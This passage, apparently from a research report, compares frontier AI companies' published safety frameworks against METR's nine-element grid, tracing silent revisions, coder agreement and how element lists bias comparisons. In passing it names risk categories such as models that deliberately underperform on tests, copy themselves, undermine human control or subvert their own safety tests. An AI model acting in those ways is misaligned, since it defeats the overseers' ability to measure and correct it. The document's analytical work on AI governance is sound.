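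The same version number can refer to different texts. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label. Most of the replacements fixed spelling or layout, but Meta made two substantive changes to version 1.1 in March 2025 without renumbering it. It deleted wording that had extended the framework to models that only matched the frontier, and it reworded the trigger for withholding a model. Researchers therefore need to keep a copy of each file and record when they downloaded it. Zhu also stored a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the file does.

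Old versions can also disappear. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework from the site that hosts it. Outsiders can still read Anthropic's list of what changed between versions but can no longer check it against those texts.

### Anthropic's rewrite, coded again

Anthropic's policy is a good test of how much a revision changes a yes/no comparison, because Anthropic calls version 3.0, published in February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new structure. For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

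A coder has to decide whether those recommendations count. METR's definitions require measures that a company will take, so the codes below are based only on Anthropic's own plans. METR marked version 2.2 yes on all nine elements.

| Element | What Anthropic promises in version 3.4 | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Four thresholds: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | Yes |
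| Weight security | To maintain or improve existing controls and run ambitious security research projects | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | Classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls, and rewards for finding ways around them | Yes |
| Halting deployment | To delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Doubtful |
| Halting development | The same | Doubtful |
| Elicitation | Nothing specific | No |
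| Evaluation timing | A Risk Report, including test results, every three to six months, and extra analysis of markedly more capable models | Yes |
| Accountability | A responsible officer, oversight by the board and a separate trust, some external review, and a roughly annual compliance review | Yes |
| Updating | Board approval of changes and a public changelog | Yes |

The clearest change is in elicitation. Anthropic's changelog records that version 2.0 required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. In version 3.4, the word "elicitation" appears only in that changelog. A generous coder might accept Anthropic's promise to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but METR looks for a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities, and Anthropic no longer gives one.

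Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company now promises delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures.

Whether this still counts as a yes depends on how strictly the coder reads METR's definition. A lenient coder could accept any promise of delay, but a strict one would object that both situations concern only models that cross the threshold for automated research, and that neither covers a close race against careless competitors. Anthropic also writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but METR asks for a commitment on these two elements.

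Anthropic's total therefore falls from nine to eight on the lenient reading and to six on the strict one. The share of yeses in the whole grid falls from 82 per cent to 81 on the lenient reading and 80 on the strict one.

Anthropic also rewrote a good deal of the text behind the six codes that did not change. On evaluation timing, it used to require a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute", or after six months' worth of improvements to a model. It now sets a schedule for reports and requires tests indirectly, because the reports must include their results. On accountability, Anthropic has given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews, but it now promises fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Under METR's definitions, the code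 is "yes" both before and after each of these changes.

Zhu found 86 material changes to individual commitments between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Of the 60 that affected existing commitments, 56 weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. A rewrite of that size changes one to three cells in the grid.

### The missing cyber threshold

The rewrite also affected cyberattacks, a threat that METR's grid does not record. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no threshold for them and that version 3.0 dropped the category.

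The claim is true of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but not of the compliance framework, which has two cyber thresholds. Version 2.2 of the policy included a promise to maintain a list of capabilities, including cyber operations, that needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. Zhu records that version 3.0 removed this promise. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns cyberattacks.

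Anthropic's entry in METR's separate list of threats would need correcting to remove cyber operations, add misaligned AI systems, and narrow chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to chemical and biological weapons.

### Texts of different ages

Anterola and colleagues make this claim in a table that compares Anthropic's February 2026 version with Google DeepMind's from September 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. The gaps between these dates are not a fault in themselves, because companies revise at different times and a framework stays in force until its owner replaces it. Mixing versions is a problem only if they were never all in force on the same day.

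The dates pass that test. Anthropic's version 3.0 was in effect from 24 February 2026 until version 3.1 replaced it on 2 April, and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and OpenAI's version 2 were both current during that period. The table is therefore accurate for about five weeks in early 2026. But it was out of date by 20 July, the date on the paper, because Anthropic had reached version 3.4 and Google DeepMind version 3.1.

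METR's twelve versions were also all in force at the same time, from 22 September 2025, when Google DeepMind published version 3.0, until xAI's revision on 30 December. The more companies a comparison includes, the shorter such a period is likely to be. Updating only one row can also create a mixture of versions that were never in force together, as would have happened if Anterola and colleagues had moved Anthropic to version 3.4 and left Google DeepMind at version 3.0.

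Using an old version of a framework affects some comparisons more than others. The finding that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold still holds for version 3.4. A comparison of thresholds for automated research would be more likely to be out of date, because Anthropic reworded that threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4.

Some of Anthropic's plans are also in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it can change without issuing a new version of the policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic plans to become better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards than the participants in its public reward programmes. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists that goal as completed on 6 October 2026 and removed from the Roadmap on 19 October. A researcher who codes such plans needs a date for the Roadmap as well as for the policy.

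### Whether a changelog can replace rereading

Zhu tested whether researchers can update a comparison by reading only what each company says it changed, which would be much easier than reading the whole new text.

Zhu compares individual commitments, which are statements that bind a company to a practice with any force from "must" to "may". For each pair of consecutive versions, Zhu looked for a counterpart to each old commitment in the new text, then for new commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 rows from twelve revisions by seven companies. Each row has one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or to a list of recommendations, or added. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened.

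A change is material if it alters who or what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change. The account could be a changelog, an announcement or a "redline" (a copy with every edit marked).

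Three cases show how the codes work. Meta used to say that it would not release a model at its high risk level, and now says that it will deploy one with sufficient mitigations. Its changelog includes this change, so Zhu codes it as announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting" the schedule but not the direction, so Zhu codes the change as partly announced. OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this, so Zhu codes the change as silent.

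From these codes Zhu calculates two versions of a "silent revision rate":

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes

lenient rate = silent / material changes

Of the 86 changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, 28 were announced, 31 were partly announced and 27 were silent. The rate of silent changes is 67 per cent (58 of 86) on a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 31 per cent (27 of 86) on a lenient count that leaves them out.

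The table combines each developer's revisions. Its last column gives the share of materially changed existing commitments that the developer weakened, removed or moved.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 63 | 63 | 39 | 62% | 24% | 88% |
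| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 22 | 21 | 16 | 63% | 27% | 59% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| All with an account | 8 | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% | 78% |
| xAI | 4 | 88 | No account | No account | No account | None | None | 65% |

A changelog is therefore a poor substitute for rereading the framework. Even on the lenient measure, companies gave no hint of three in ten material changes, and xAI published no account of its changes. The rates depend partly on how finely Zhu divided the text, because a company that describes its changes by theme will miss more of them if each theme contains many commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

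Redlines do better, though only Anthropic publishes them, and it did not publish one for version 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked. Anthropic's two written accounts of the revision left two of the five unannounced or only partly announced. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes two minor updates that do not significantly change the policy's substance, while Zhu codes four commitments as weakened and one as added. A redline cannot settle such disagreements because it shows every edit without marking which ones matter.

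Across all twelve revisions, 75 per cent of the existing commitments that changed became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Zhu also reports that companies are quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, but this finding is less secure. The rates of quiet change are 70 and 52 per cent on the strict measure, but 33 and 30 per cent on the lenient one, where chance could easily explain the gap. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about the direction or substance when they weaken something. Zhu does not infer that they intend to conceal anything.

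New legal duties may not solve the problem. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the European code must supply a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu notes that neither rule requires a list of each changed commitment, and proposes that regulators require one. The strict rate was 60 per cent for three revisions before the Californian law took effect and 67 per cent for five afterwards. These are too few revisions to show whether the law made a difference.

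### Language models as coders

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first coding of the 710 rows, following Zhu's codebook. Zhu then checked 244 rows individually, including every material change that the model coded with low confidence. Zhu accepted the other 466 after examining 45 of them and changing one.

The same model then coded all 710 rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. The three runs agreed well, but they marked changes as partly announced much more often than Zhu had. Zhu reread all 249 rows on which any run disagreed with the existing code, and fresh copies of the model coded those rows again without seeing Zhu's decisions. Disagreements remained on 92 rows, and Zhu changed 37 of them. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

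Zhu measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, whose values mean much the same as those of Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The last column below covers only rows where the coder had to choose between announced, partly announced and silent.

| Check | Rows | Is the change material? | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, compared with one another | 710 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
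| Blind re-coding, compared with Zhu's revised codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models, compared with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.59 and 0.60 |

The 0.43 understates agreement, because the coders matched on 93 per cent of those rows, nearly all of which were material. The low figures in the last column are a real weakness. They come mainly from disagreement over whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and both the strict rate and the contrast between weakening and strengthening depend on that distinction. On the fifty-row sample, though, the other two models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, against 58 under Zhu's codes, so the overall strict rate depends little on which of these coders is right.

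The lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent after Zhu reread the disputed rows, largely because 84 codes changed from silent to partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both codes as silent, fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The documents did not change, so the fall in the lenient rate came entirely from how Zhu and the models applied the codebook.

Zhu acknowledges that no other person coded the documents independently. The same researcher wrote the codebook, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes, so the checks show that the rules can be applied consistently, but not that they are the right rules. All the models used as coders came from Anthropic, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the silent revision rates. Nothing in the results suggests favouritism, but a model from another developer and a second human coder would have been useful checks. Zhu has published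 the documents, the codes and the fifty-row sample, so other researchers can carry out both.

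## How the list of elements is drawn up

A researcher can take the list of elements from frameworks that companies have already written, as METR did, from risk standards used in other industries, or from the companies' own account of what their frameworks share. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all nine elements in METR's grid, but researchers who compared the same five companies' frameworks with outside standards found something missing at every stage.

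### Rows from outside standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo led from the University of Oxford, compares the five frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It relies mainly on ISO 31000, which covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. It also draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

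The memo covers five frameworks, chosen as "among the most established and longstanding". That is only partly true, since Meta's and Microsoft's date from February 2025, later than Naver's and Magic's. The memo also cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company had replaced 17 days before the memo appeared.

The standards divide risk management into an organisational system and a process, and Ziosi and colleagues split these into six parts. For each part, they described what the standards call for and how the frameworks handle it.

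| Part | What the standards call for | What the five frameworks contain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management system | Top managers who answer for risk, a separate body that oversees them, and enough resources | A named officer or group, and in some cases a board committee; most are unclear about resources |
| Risk criteria | Stated terms for judging a risk, including how to measure its consequences and likelihood | Capability thresholds, mostly in words, with little explanation of why the company chose them |
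| Risk identification | A comprehensive search for foreseeable risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as weapons and cyberattacks; Meta also consults outside experts about new risks |
| Risk analysis | Several techniques that lead to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Mainly tests of models, with no clear route from a score to a level of risk |
| Risk evaluation | A comparison of the analysis with the criteria, before and after safeguards | A comparison of test results with thresholds; Microsoft makes it both before and after safeguards |
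| Risk treatment | A justified choice of safeguards, a plan for applying them, and a judgement of the risk that remains | Lists of safeguards, mostly without a plan; OpenAI explains how it selects them |

The frameworks and the standards therefore share an outline in which someone senior is responsible and the company sets criteria, compares its findings with them, acts on the result and later revises the document. They differ in how they link these steps. In aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, whereas a typical capability threshold describes what a model can do and gives no figure for how likely harm would then be.

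The standards have gaps too. Ziosi and colleagues found that the general standards do not explicitly cover channels for reporting serious incidents, and that standards rarely include external testing of models or quick early tests that trigger deeper ones. Giving a model extra tools during a test, which METR would count towards elicitation, was new to AI risk standards. A list taken only from the standards could therefore lack a row for elicitation, one of METR's nine elements. ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and the existing AI standards were designed for systems with a narrower purpose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a more direct conflict, in which new practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

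The memo has no codes or counts. Ziosi and colleagues write that "most", "some" or few frameworks do something and name companies as examples, so nobody could turn their findings into a grid without rereading the frameworks. They also say repeatedly that companies may have internal practices they do not publish.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, draws a harsher conclusion from a similar exercise. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) compares five frameworks with what mature fields expect of a risk assessment and argues that the gaps reflect real inadequacies in the companies' plans, though the framework documents alone cannot establish that. MIRI does identify a weakness in any list borrowed from other industries, which is that an AI model, unlike an aircraft, might subvert its own safety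 test.

### The companies' own account

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association. When it published its report on risks and thresholds, its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report reviews how these companies decide which risks belong in a framework. It lists four features of a suitable risk, which closely match OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability but leave out measurability.

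The Forum says "consensus is emerging" around three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as a model that automates AI research or acts against human intentions. As evidence, it reports that every member's framework covers at least two of the three. This is weak evidence, because it could be true of all six companies even if none of them covered autonomous behaviour.

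METR's December 2025 list of the threats in each framework allows a better comparison, and it shows more consensus among the association's members than outside it. If any mention of a threat counts, the six members cover 17 of 18 combinations of company and area. The exception is Meta, which treats automated AI research as something that could enhance other capabilities and not as a separate threat. The other six companies in METR's grid cover 12 of 18, not counting Cohere's mention of malware.

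The Forum also covers a shared feature for which METR has no row. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements when another developer is less careful, and Google's and Anthropic's frameworks have similar provisions. GovAI's policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies only recently began to measure their risk against competitors' models. The Forum presents the choice of baseline as an open problem. A company that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful rivals, but if each company measures its model only against what is already available, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

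These are the same three companies whose frameworks METR used to draw up its list. If METR had redrawn the list from their 2025 texts, it could have added such provisions as a tenth common element. All nine elements on METR's list are precautions, so the grid does not record the exceptions that companies share.

### Elements chosen because companies shared them

An element listed because the first three frameworks all had it will score high even if it is not especially common. Suppose each framework has a 50 per cent chance of containing any given element, and a researcher considers 24 elements. On average, three of them will appear in all of the first three frameworks. If the researcher keeps only those three, the first three companies score 100 per cent and nine later ones score about 50. The average across all twelve is about 62.5 per cent, although the true rate is 50.

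Leaving the first three companies out of the count removes this error and lowers the share of yeses in METR's grid from 82 to 77 per cent, but it does not correct for elements that never reached the list. If METR had started from Cohere and NVIDIA, only four of its nine elements would have qualified: weight security, deployment mitigations, accountability and updating. It might also have added unlawful discrimination, which only these two companies name as a risk in METR's list of threats. The twelve companies would then have had 49 yeses out of 60, still 82 per cent, on a grid that included discrimination but not capability thresholds.

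### What the frameworks leave out

A list of elements drawn from the frameworks leaves out anything that none of them include. Every "no" in METR's grid is for an element that at least seven companies have.

Comparing the frameworks with outside standards suggests rows that may be missing from the list. Ziosi and colleagues report that frameworks tend not to mention the limits of what is known about the risks they cover, and often do not connect thresholds to likelihoods and consequences. Their memo names no exception among the five on either point. All five probably share these omissions, but this is not proven, because the memo describes tendencies and does not examine each company in turn.

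Whole risks can disappear in the same way. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Maynard, 2026) compares safety and compliance documents Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard argues that four filters determine which risks stay in a framework a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. He uses "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select for it.

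His main example is persuasion. OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories in December 2023, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it, saying it did not fit a framework aimed at severe harms, and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations, which had no published thresholds. In May 2026 much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, although OpenAI called its approach exploratory.

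Maynard attributes the return to new legal requirements in California and Europe. Europe's are the likelier cause. The European code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must address, whereas the American state bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

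Maynard writes that manipulation is absent from most of the frameworks that companies chose for themselves, though Google DeepMind and NVIDIA both include it. The example shows how an omission can escape notice. A researcher who listed OpenAI's risks in 2023 would have had a row for persuasion, but one who started in 2025 would have had no such row in which to record a "no". Maynard's paper is a preprint that he rewrote from a draft developed with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, but readers can check the change in OpenAI's list against its published documents.

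### Common ancestors and prescribed contents

If twelve companies include an element because they all followed one text, the count of twelve is closer to one decision than to twelve. METR is one such common source, since it first proposed these frameworks and later listed the elements they share. The Seoul commitments are another. Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* summarises them as asking signatories to set thresholds, specify what would happen if a model approached or crossed one, and maintain governance and accountability.

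The law now prescribes much the same contents. The table sets METR's elements beside California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Code of Practice.

| Element | Senate Bill 53 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached |
| Weight security | Protection of unreleased weights | Adequate protection of models and physical infrastructure |
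| Deployment mitigations | Mitigations based on the results of risk assessments | Mitigations that withstand attempts to get around them |
| Halting deployment | A review of risks and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy | No release unless the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Halting development | Nothing | No further development unless the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Elicitation | Nothing | State-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's abilities |
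| Evaluation timing | Summaries of risk assessments by the time of release | Tests at set trigger points and a full assessment before release |
| Accountability | Internal governance and the use of outside assessors | Regular reports on leading models to the EU AI Office |
| Updating | The new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | A changelog that explains how and why the framework changed |

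The Californian requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For the most part, they require a company to describe its approach to each subject. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design the practices themselves and gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Two companies can therefore comply under the same heading with very different measures.

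Companies also influenced the legal lists. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes Senate Bill 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability. CSIS compared nine texts on governing frontier AI, including six state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator to Senate Bill 53, then removed it. So the elements shared by all nine texts partly reflect what companies were already willing to accept.

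The newest framework in METR's December 2025 grid is from 22 September 2025, a week before California's governor signed the bill. Companies therefore cannot have included the elements marked "yes" to comply with a law already in place, though they may have anticipated it. The two elements that the Californian law leaves out are also the least common in the grid, which again suggests that the law followed practice.

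For later frameworks the order is reversed. A "yes" on one of the seven elements that California's law covers may show only that a company subject to the law complied. The other two elements are more informative, at least for companies that have not signed the European code, which covers all nine. Anthropic's most recent policy has no specific promise on elicitation, one of those two elements, but one company is not enough to establish a pattern.

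Outside standards may not stay independent either. The law firm Skadden's summary, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), notes that the law requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Companies will therefore have a legal reason to cite ISO standards, and a comparison that lists "best practices" could help define what the law expects.

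### How universal elements raise agreement

To summarize how similar the frameworks are in one figure, a researcher can count the elements coded the same for each pair of companies, then average the counts across all pairs. Naver and NVIDIA, for example, match on five of METR's nine elements. Both have the three that every company has, and both lack thresholds and elicitation.

Counting by element is quicker. Twelve companies make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. If *k* companies have an element, the pairs that match on it are those in which both have it and those in which neither does:

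matching pairs = k(k − 1)/2 + (12 − k)(11 − k)/2

| Element | Companies with it | Both have it | Neither has it | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Weight security | 11 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Halting deployment | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Halting development | 8 | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Elicitation | 7 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
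| Evaluation timing | 9 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| Accountability | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Updating | 12 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Total | 89 | 410 | 25 | 435 |

Comparing 66 pairs of frameworks on nine elements gives 594 possible matches. Of these, 435 occur, so average agreement is 73 per cent. The three universal elements match in every pair, which accounts for 198 of the 435 matches. Without them, agreement falls to 237 of 396, or 60 per cent.

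Even 60 per cent is less agreement than it sounds. With twelve companies, the measure cannot fall below 45 per cent, because an element that splits them six against six still produces 30 matching pairs out of 66. Scattering the 89 yeses at random over the grid would give average agreement of 71 per cent, and doing the same with the 53 yeses on the six other elements would give 61 per cent. The actual figures of 73 and 60 per cent are almost the same, so they show little beyond how common yeses are.

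The next table shows what happens when the list changes and the frameworks do not. The added rows are invented.

| List | Share of yeses | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| METR's nine elements | 89 of 108 (82%) | 435 of 594 (73%) |
| Without the three universal elements | 53 of 72 (74%) | 237 of 396 (60%) |
| METR's nine and three more that every company has | 125 of 144 (87%) | 633 of 792 (80%) |
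| METR's nine and three that no company has | 89 of 144 (62%) | 633 of 792 (80%) |

Adding three trivial rows, such as whether the document has a title, would raise both the share of yeses and the agreement between companies. Adding three demanding rows, taken from outside standards and met by no company, would lower the share of yeses by 20 percentage points but raise agreement by seven, because companies that all omit the same element also count as agreeing.

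Whether to drop the universal elements depends on the purpose. An official looking for duties that every company already accepts needs those three most. A researcher who wants to know where the companies differ learns nothing from them. But dropping rows because every company has them biases the average downwards, much as choosing rows because companies share them biases it upwards. The separate counts, such as seven of twelve for elicitation, avoid this problem because adding or removing one row doesn't change the others.

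## What counts as proof that an element is present

After choosing the elements, a researcher still needs a rule for what a company must have written to earn a yes in each cell of the grid. Anyone who concludes from the grid that developers' policies are aligned assumes that a yes stands for the same commitment in every framework. This assumption is easy to test in the edition METR published on 9 December 2025, which prints at least one passage for each of the 89 yeses.

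### What a yes leaves out

A coder who records only yes or no leaves out at least five details of a commitment. The first is what triggers it, such as a model reaching a threshold. The second is its force, which usually depends on whether the company writes that it will do something, may do it or merely recommends it. The third is how specific it is, which matters because an outsider cannot check a vague promise. The last two are its exceptions and who decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response is enough.

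Force is the easiest of these to grade. In the codebook for *Silent Revision*, Zhu ranks verbs on four levels. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are at the top, along with plain descriptions of current practice. Below them come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu also treats every item in a list introduced by "including" as part of the commitment, but treats items after "for example" or "such as" only as illustrations. METR does not state which verbs count as a "commitment" and which as an "intention".

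A framework can change materially and still be marked yes on every element. Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025, between METR's two editions of that year, and METR marked it yes on all nine elements both times. Zhu traced 32 material changes between the versions, of which 17 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, seven strengthened one and eight added one. The table gives an example for each of the five features. A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for judging a system safe enough, and red-teaming means having testers attack it.

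| Feature | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | AI progress speeding up substantially "from historical rates" |
| Force | The safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Specificity | A list of what monitoring after release draws on | "Post-market monitoring", without the list |
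| Exceptions | No provision for risk relative to competitors | Risk relative to competitors may inform deployment decisions |
| Who decides | Three named councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

These changes don't make METR's yes wrong, because Google DeepMind still has thresholds, safeguards and a process for reviewing them. But the missing details make it harder to hold the company to its framework. Under the old wording, an official could have checked whether Google DeepMind's models had crossed the research threshold by measuring progress against 2020–2024, but now the official would first have to choose a baseline.

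### Capability thresholds

METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks. The most detailed ones define several tiers and describe what a model can do at each. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's ability to help with weapons as low, medium, high or critical, and strengthens its safeguards starting at high. Whether companies draw the lines between tiers in the same place is a separate question. METR counted some of the nine frameworks on evidence other than tiers.

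Magic, for instance, calls its levels "high-level, illustrative" and lists biological weapons only as a potential concern. It promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models, and a score above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, triggers that work. A coder who marks Magic as a yes is therefore partly crediting a plan to finish its thresholds later. Magic's illustrations are quite precise, though. One describes a model that cuts the cost of finding new software vulnerabilities, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold for an expert attacker. G42 describes a model that could automate powerful attacks "in a way that could cause critical damage", which is much harder to test. A coder would prefer G42's passage or Magic's depending on whether they cared more about force or specificity.

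A single company can also have both settled and tentative thresholds. Google DeepMind has settled levels for weapons and cyberattacks, an "exploratory" level for harmful manipulation, and two levels for models that might undermine human control, which it marks as illustrative. Coding thresholds as simply present or absent records all of these as a single yes.

xAI's case is the most doubtful. To support the yes, METR quotes a sentence in which xAI refers to quantitative thresholds that it "may utilize". Elsewhere METR quotes the thresholds themselves, which are pass marks on two tests. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

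These pass marks measure how a model behaves, whereas METR's definition is about what a model can do. A model that could guide an expert through making a pathogen would pass the first test if it refused 97 of every 100 restricted questions, while a model that knew almost nothing but tried to answer them all would presumably fail. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so it would worry more about the first model. A coder who followed METR's definition closely could therefore mark xAI absent, leaving eight of the twelve companies marked present. xAI's numbers are still easier to apply than most of the descriptions in the row.

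METR's separate table of the threats each framework covers has a similar problem. It lists cyber operations for Anthropic, although Anthropic had set no threshold for them, and it does not mark which threats have thresholds.

METR also treats OpenAI differently from Anthropic. OpenAI's framework has five "research categories", which include models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI, like Anthropic, describes these as areas that need more work before it can set thresholds. METR introduces the two companies' lists in almost the same words, as threats that may enter a later version, but includes only Anthropic's in the table. A consistent codebook rule would either remove one threat from Anthropic's entry or add five to OpenAI's.

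### Deployment mitigations

All twelve companies are coded "yes" for deployment mitigations, but the passages behind those codes describe different things. Google DeepMind promises a procedure. When a model reaches one of the company's misuse thresholds, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case, and the company releases the model only after the responsible body finds the case adequate. The same rule applies to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind gives examples of safeguards it may use, such as monitoring and checking users' identities, but does not commit to any of them.

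G42 promises that its safeguards will achieve certain results. At the second of its four levels, even a determined attacker should not be able to reliably get weapons advice from the model. At the fourth, the safeguards should withstand concerted attempts backed by a state. METR's evidence for Cohere is part of a table in Cohere's framework that lists blocklists, classifiers, human review, and filters against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads). Cohere says it already applies these mitigations, so the passage ranks high for force, but it has no capability trigger and does not state how well the tools must work.

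A safety case and a blocklist provide different information, so neither should simply be ranked above the other. Google DeepMind's framework is much more useful to an official who wants to know how a company will decide whether its safeguards are good enough, while Cohere's is more useful to a customer who wants to know which safeguards are running today.

Two other passages are weaker evidence. Magic gives two examples of mitigations it "might employ", refusal training and monitoring of outputs, and promises to publish the full set once it has implemented its policy. The yes for NVIDIA is based on a sentence saying it will restrict customers from using NeMo Customizer, its tool for retraining models, to retrain frontier models without safeguards. This protects against misuse by removing a model's refusals, but not against a person who simply asks the model for help. The sentence contains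 the word "also", so NVIDIA presumably describes other measures nearby, and METR may have chosen a weaker passage than it needed to.

A stricter rule would change which companies look alike. METR gives NVIDIA and Naver the same code on this element, and both have five yeses in METR's grid. If a coder required a company to establish that its safeguards work before it releases a model, NVIDIA's passage would fail, but Naver's would pass because Naver writes that it should deploy systems only if the safeguards "have proven effective".

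### Accountability

METR defines accountability to include internal and external oversight, and counts scrutiny by outside experts and publication of safety information as external. The table summarises METR's passages for this element.

| Company | Who is responsible | Outside scrutiny or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Responsible Scaling Officer | A third-party review of procedure about once a year; public summaries |
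| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Public results; third-party tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and they are available |
| Google DeepMind | No named officer or body | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
| Magic | A staff member who reports to the board every quarter | Possible help from outside advisers with testing |
| Naver | A working group and the board | None |
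| Meta | "A leadership team" | Outside experts "where appropriate" |
| G42 | A governance board of four officeholders | None here, but an annual external review under another element |
| Cohere | The Chief Scientist | Public documentation |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance | Public information on capabilities and risk level |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, including the Chief Security Officer | Public information on safety tests at each launch |
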